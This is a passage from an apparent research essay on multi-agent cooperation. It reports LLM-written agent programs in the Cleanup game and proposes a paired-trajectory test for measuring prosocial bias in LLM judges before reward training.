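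*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) used Cleanup, which has the same dilemma as the river environment in *OpenSocialJax*, where apples need a clean river to grow. Each of the ten agents earns a point per apple and loses a point for cleaning. After each round of revision, the model received either the average reward per agent alone or that reward with four social measures, including total reward and equality. In both cases, the model was instructed to maximise the reward per agent.

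Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs earned 2.75 points per step for the whole group with the social measures, up from 1.79 without them. Equality, which is 1 when all agents earn the same, rose from 0.13 to 0.54. Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs improved less, from 1.14 to 1.37 points. Each average comes from only three runs, and for Gemini the results with and without the measures overlap.

Gallego attributes the gain to the extra measures, which help identify why average reward is low. Reward alone does not show whether too few agents are cleaning or too many. Apples run out early if too few clean, and equality is low if too many do, because the cleaners do the work while others eat. In Gathering, an apple-collecting game without a river, the extra measures made almost no difference to total reward.

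The higher equality is not evidence of a prosocial bias, because the model never has to choose between its own side and another. All ten agents run the same program, so maximising the average reward per agent is the same as maximising the group's total.

In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 redesign the whole procedure, including the prompts and feedback given to the program-writing model. Claude's target was the group's total reward in four Cleanup runs and the worst-off agent's reward in another four.

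| Program writer | Target | Group reward per step | Equality | Reward of the worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Total reward | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Worst-off agent | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Total reward | 3.12 | 0.66 | −196 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Worst-off agent | 2.57 | 0.91 | 179 |

*Averages of two runs each, from Gallego. The last column covers a whole episode of 1,000 steps.*

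Claude Opus added an explicit fairness mechanism, usually a rota for cleaning, in all four runs that targeted the worst-off agent and in none of the runs that targeted the total. When the target was the total, some agents always cleaned and finished with heavy losses. A model with a strong default preference for equality might have added a rota anyway, especially for Gemini, where it would have reduced the total by only about 1%. This is modest evidence that a recent model pursues its goal without adding fairness on its own. But a simulator calculated the target, so the result does not show how Claude Opus would score a trajectory itself.

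The study also shows that equality can be a misleading measure. One run with a competing method, which only rewrites prompts, ended with every agent cleaning and none eating. Equality was a perfect 1.00, but the group lost almost 3 points per step.

### A test with paired trajectories

A developer can measure a judge's prosocial bias before training an agent by having the judge score pairs of records in which the agent does equally well at its task but treats its partner differently. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as the true reward plus bias plus random error. If the true reward is the same for both records, any average difference in score must come from bias.

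Suitable pairs are hard to find. With the standard matrix, an agent earns 30 points over ten rounds if both players always cooperate, and also if it always defects against a partner who cooperates five times and defects five times. The partner ends with 30 points in the first record and 5 in the second. But the defector earned the most possible against its partner, while the cooperator could have earned 50, so a judge could reasonably prefer the defector's play.

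A game in which helping doesn't lower the agent's own score avoids this. Suppose the agent gets 3 points in each of ten rounds and decides each time whether its partner gets 3 points or nothing. The partner makes no moves. In one record the agent always helps, and in the other it helps only in the last round. The agent ends with 30 points in both, while the partner ends with 30 in the first and 3 in the second. Both records end with the same move because Yadav and colleagues found that judges can put too much weight on the last one. Both should use neutral labels, and they should print the totals so that arithmetic errors don't look like bias.

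The judge then scores each record in a fresh conversation under three prompts.

| Prompt | Correct gap (helpful record minus unhelpful one) | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Score only the agent's own points | Zero | A positive gap is prosocial bias |
| Score the players' combined points | Positive | No gap means that the judge overlooks the partner's points |
| Score how well the agent played | None defined | The gap is the judge's default preference |

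A gap under the third prompt isn't a mistake, since many users would prefer the agent that helped without losing points. It becomes a problem if the developer wanted the agent to maximize points and assumed that "played well" would be read that way.

To interpret the size of the gap, the developer also needs pairs in which the partner's points are equal and the agent's differ. Suppose a judge gives a score of 80 to an agent with 30 points and 60 to an agent with 20, or 2 score points for each point the agent earns. If the same judge gives the helpful record 80 and the unhelpful one 53, it adds 1 score point for each of the 27 extra points the partner earned. Its altruism weight is then about 0.5, which by the worked model's thresholds is enough to reward cooperating with defectors but not with cooperators. This calculation assumes that scores rise at a constant rate with points, so the developer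 should repeat it with other amounts.

Inequality aversion could produce the same gap, because the unhelpful record is also the unequal one. A third kind of pair distinguishes altruism from inequality aversion. The agent again has 30 points in both records, but the partner has 30 in one and 57 in the other. An altruistic judge scores the record with 57 higher, while an inequality-averse judge scores the equal one higher.

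The developer should report the gap for each model and prompt separately, with its margin of error. An average over models could hide large biases in opposite directions, especially since prompts shifted different models' reputation verdicts in different ways. A panel of judges does not correct a bias that its members share. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) finds that trained models pick up a judge's systematic errors, and that a jury of judges preserves a doubt that all its members share.

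Even a small gap can matter in training, because the method Anantaprayoon and colleagues used divides score differences by the group's standard deviation. If eight attempts all earn 30 points before any bonus and the judge's scores contain no random error, a consistent 1-point bonus for helping is the only difference between them. The division then gives it as much influence as a 50-point bonus would have. Random errors in the scores would weaken this effect, which is strongest late in training, when most attempts succeed at the task.

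The final check is to train the same small agent separately on the game's points and on the judge's scores under each prompt, in a game where helping a partner loses the agent points. If the judge's gap on the paired test predicts how many points the agent gives up for its partner, the test is a quick way to screen judges before training. Otherwise, the developer has to examine trained agents.
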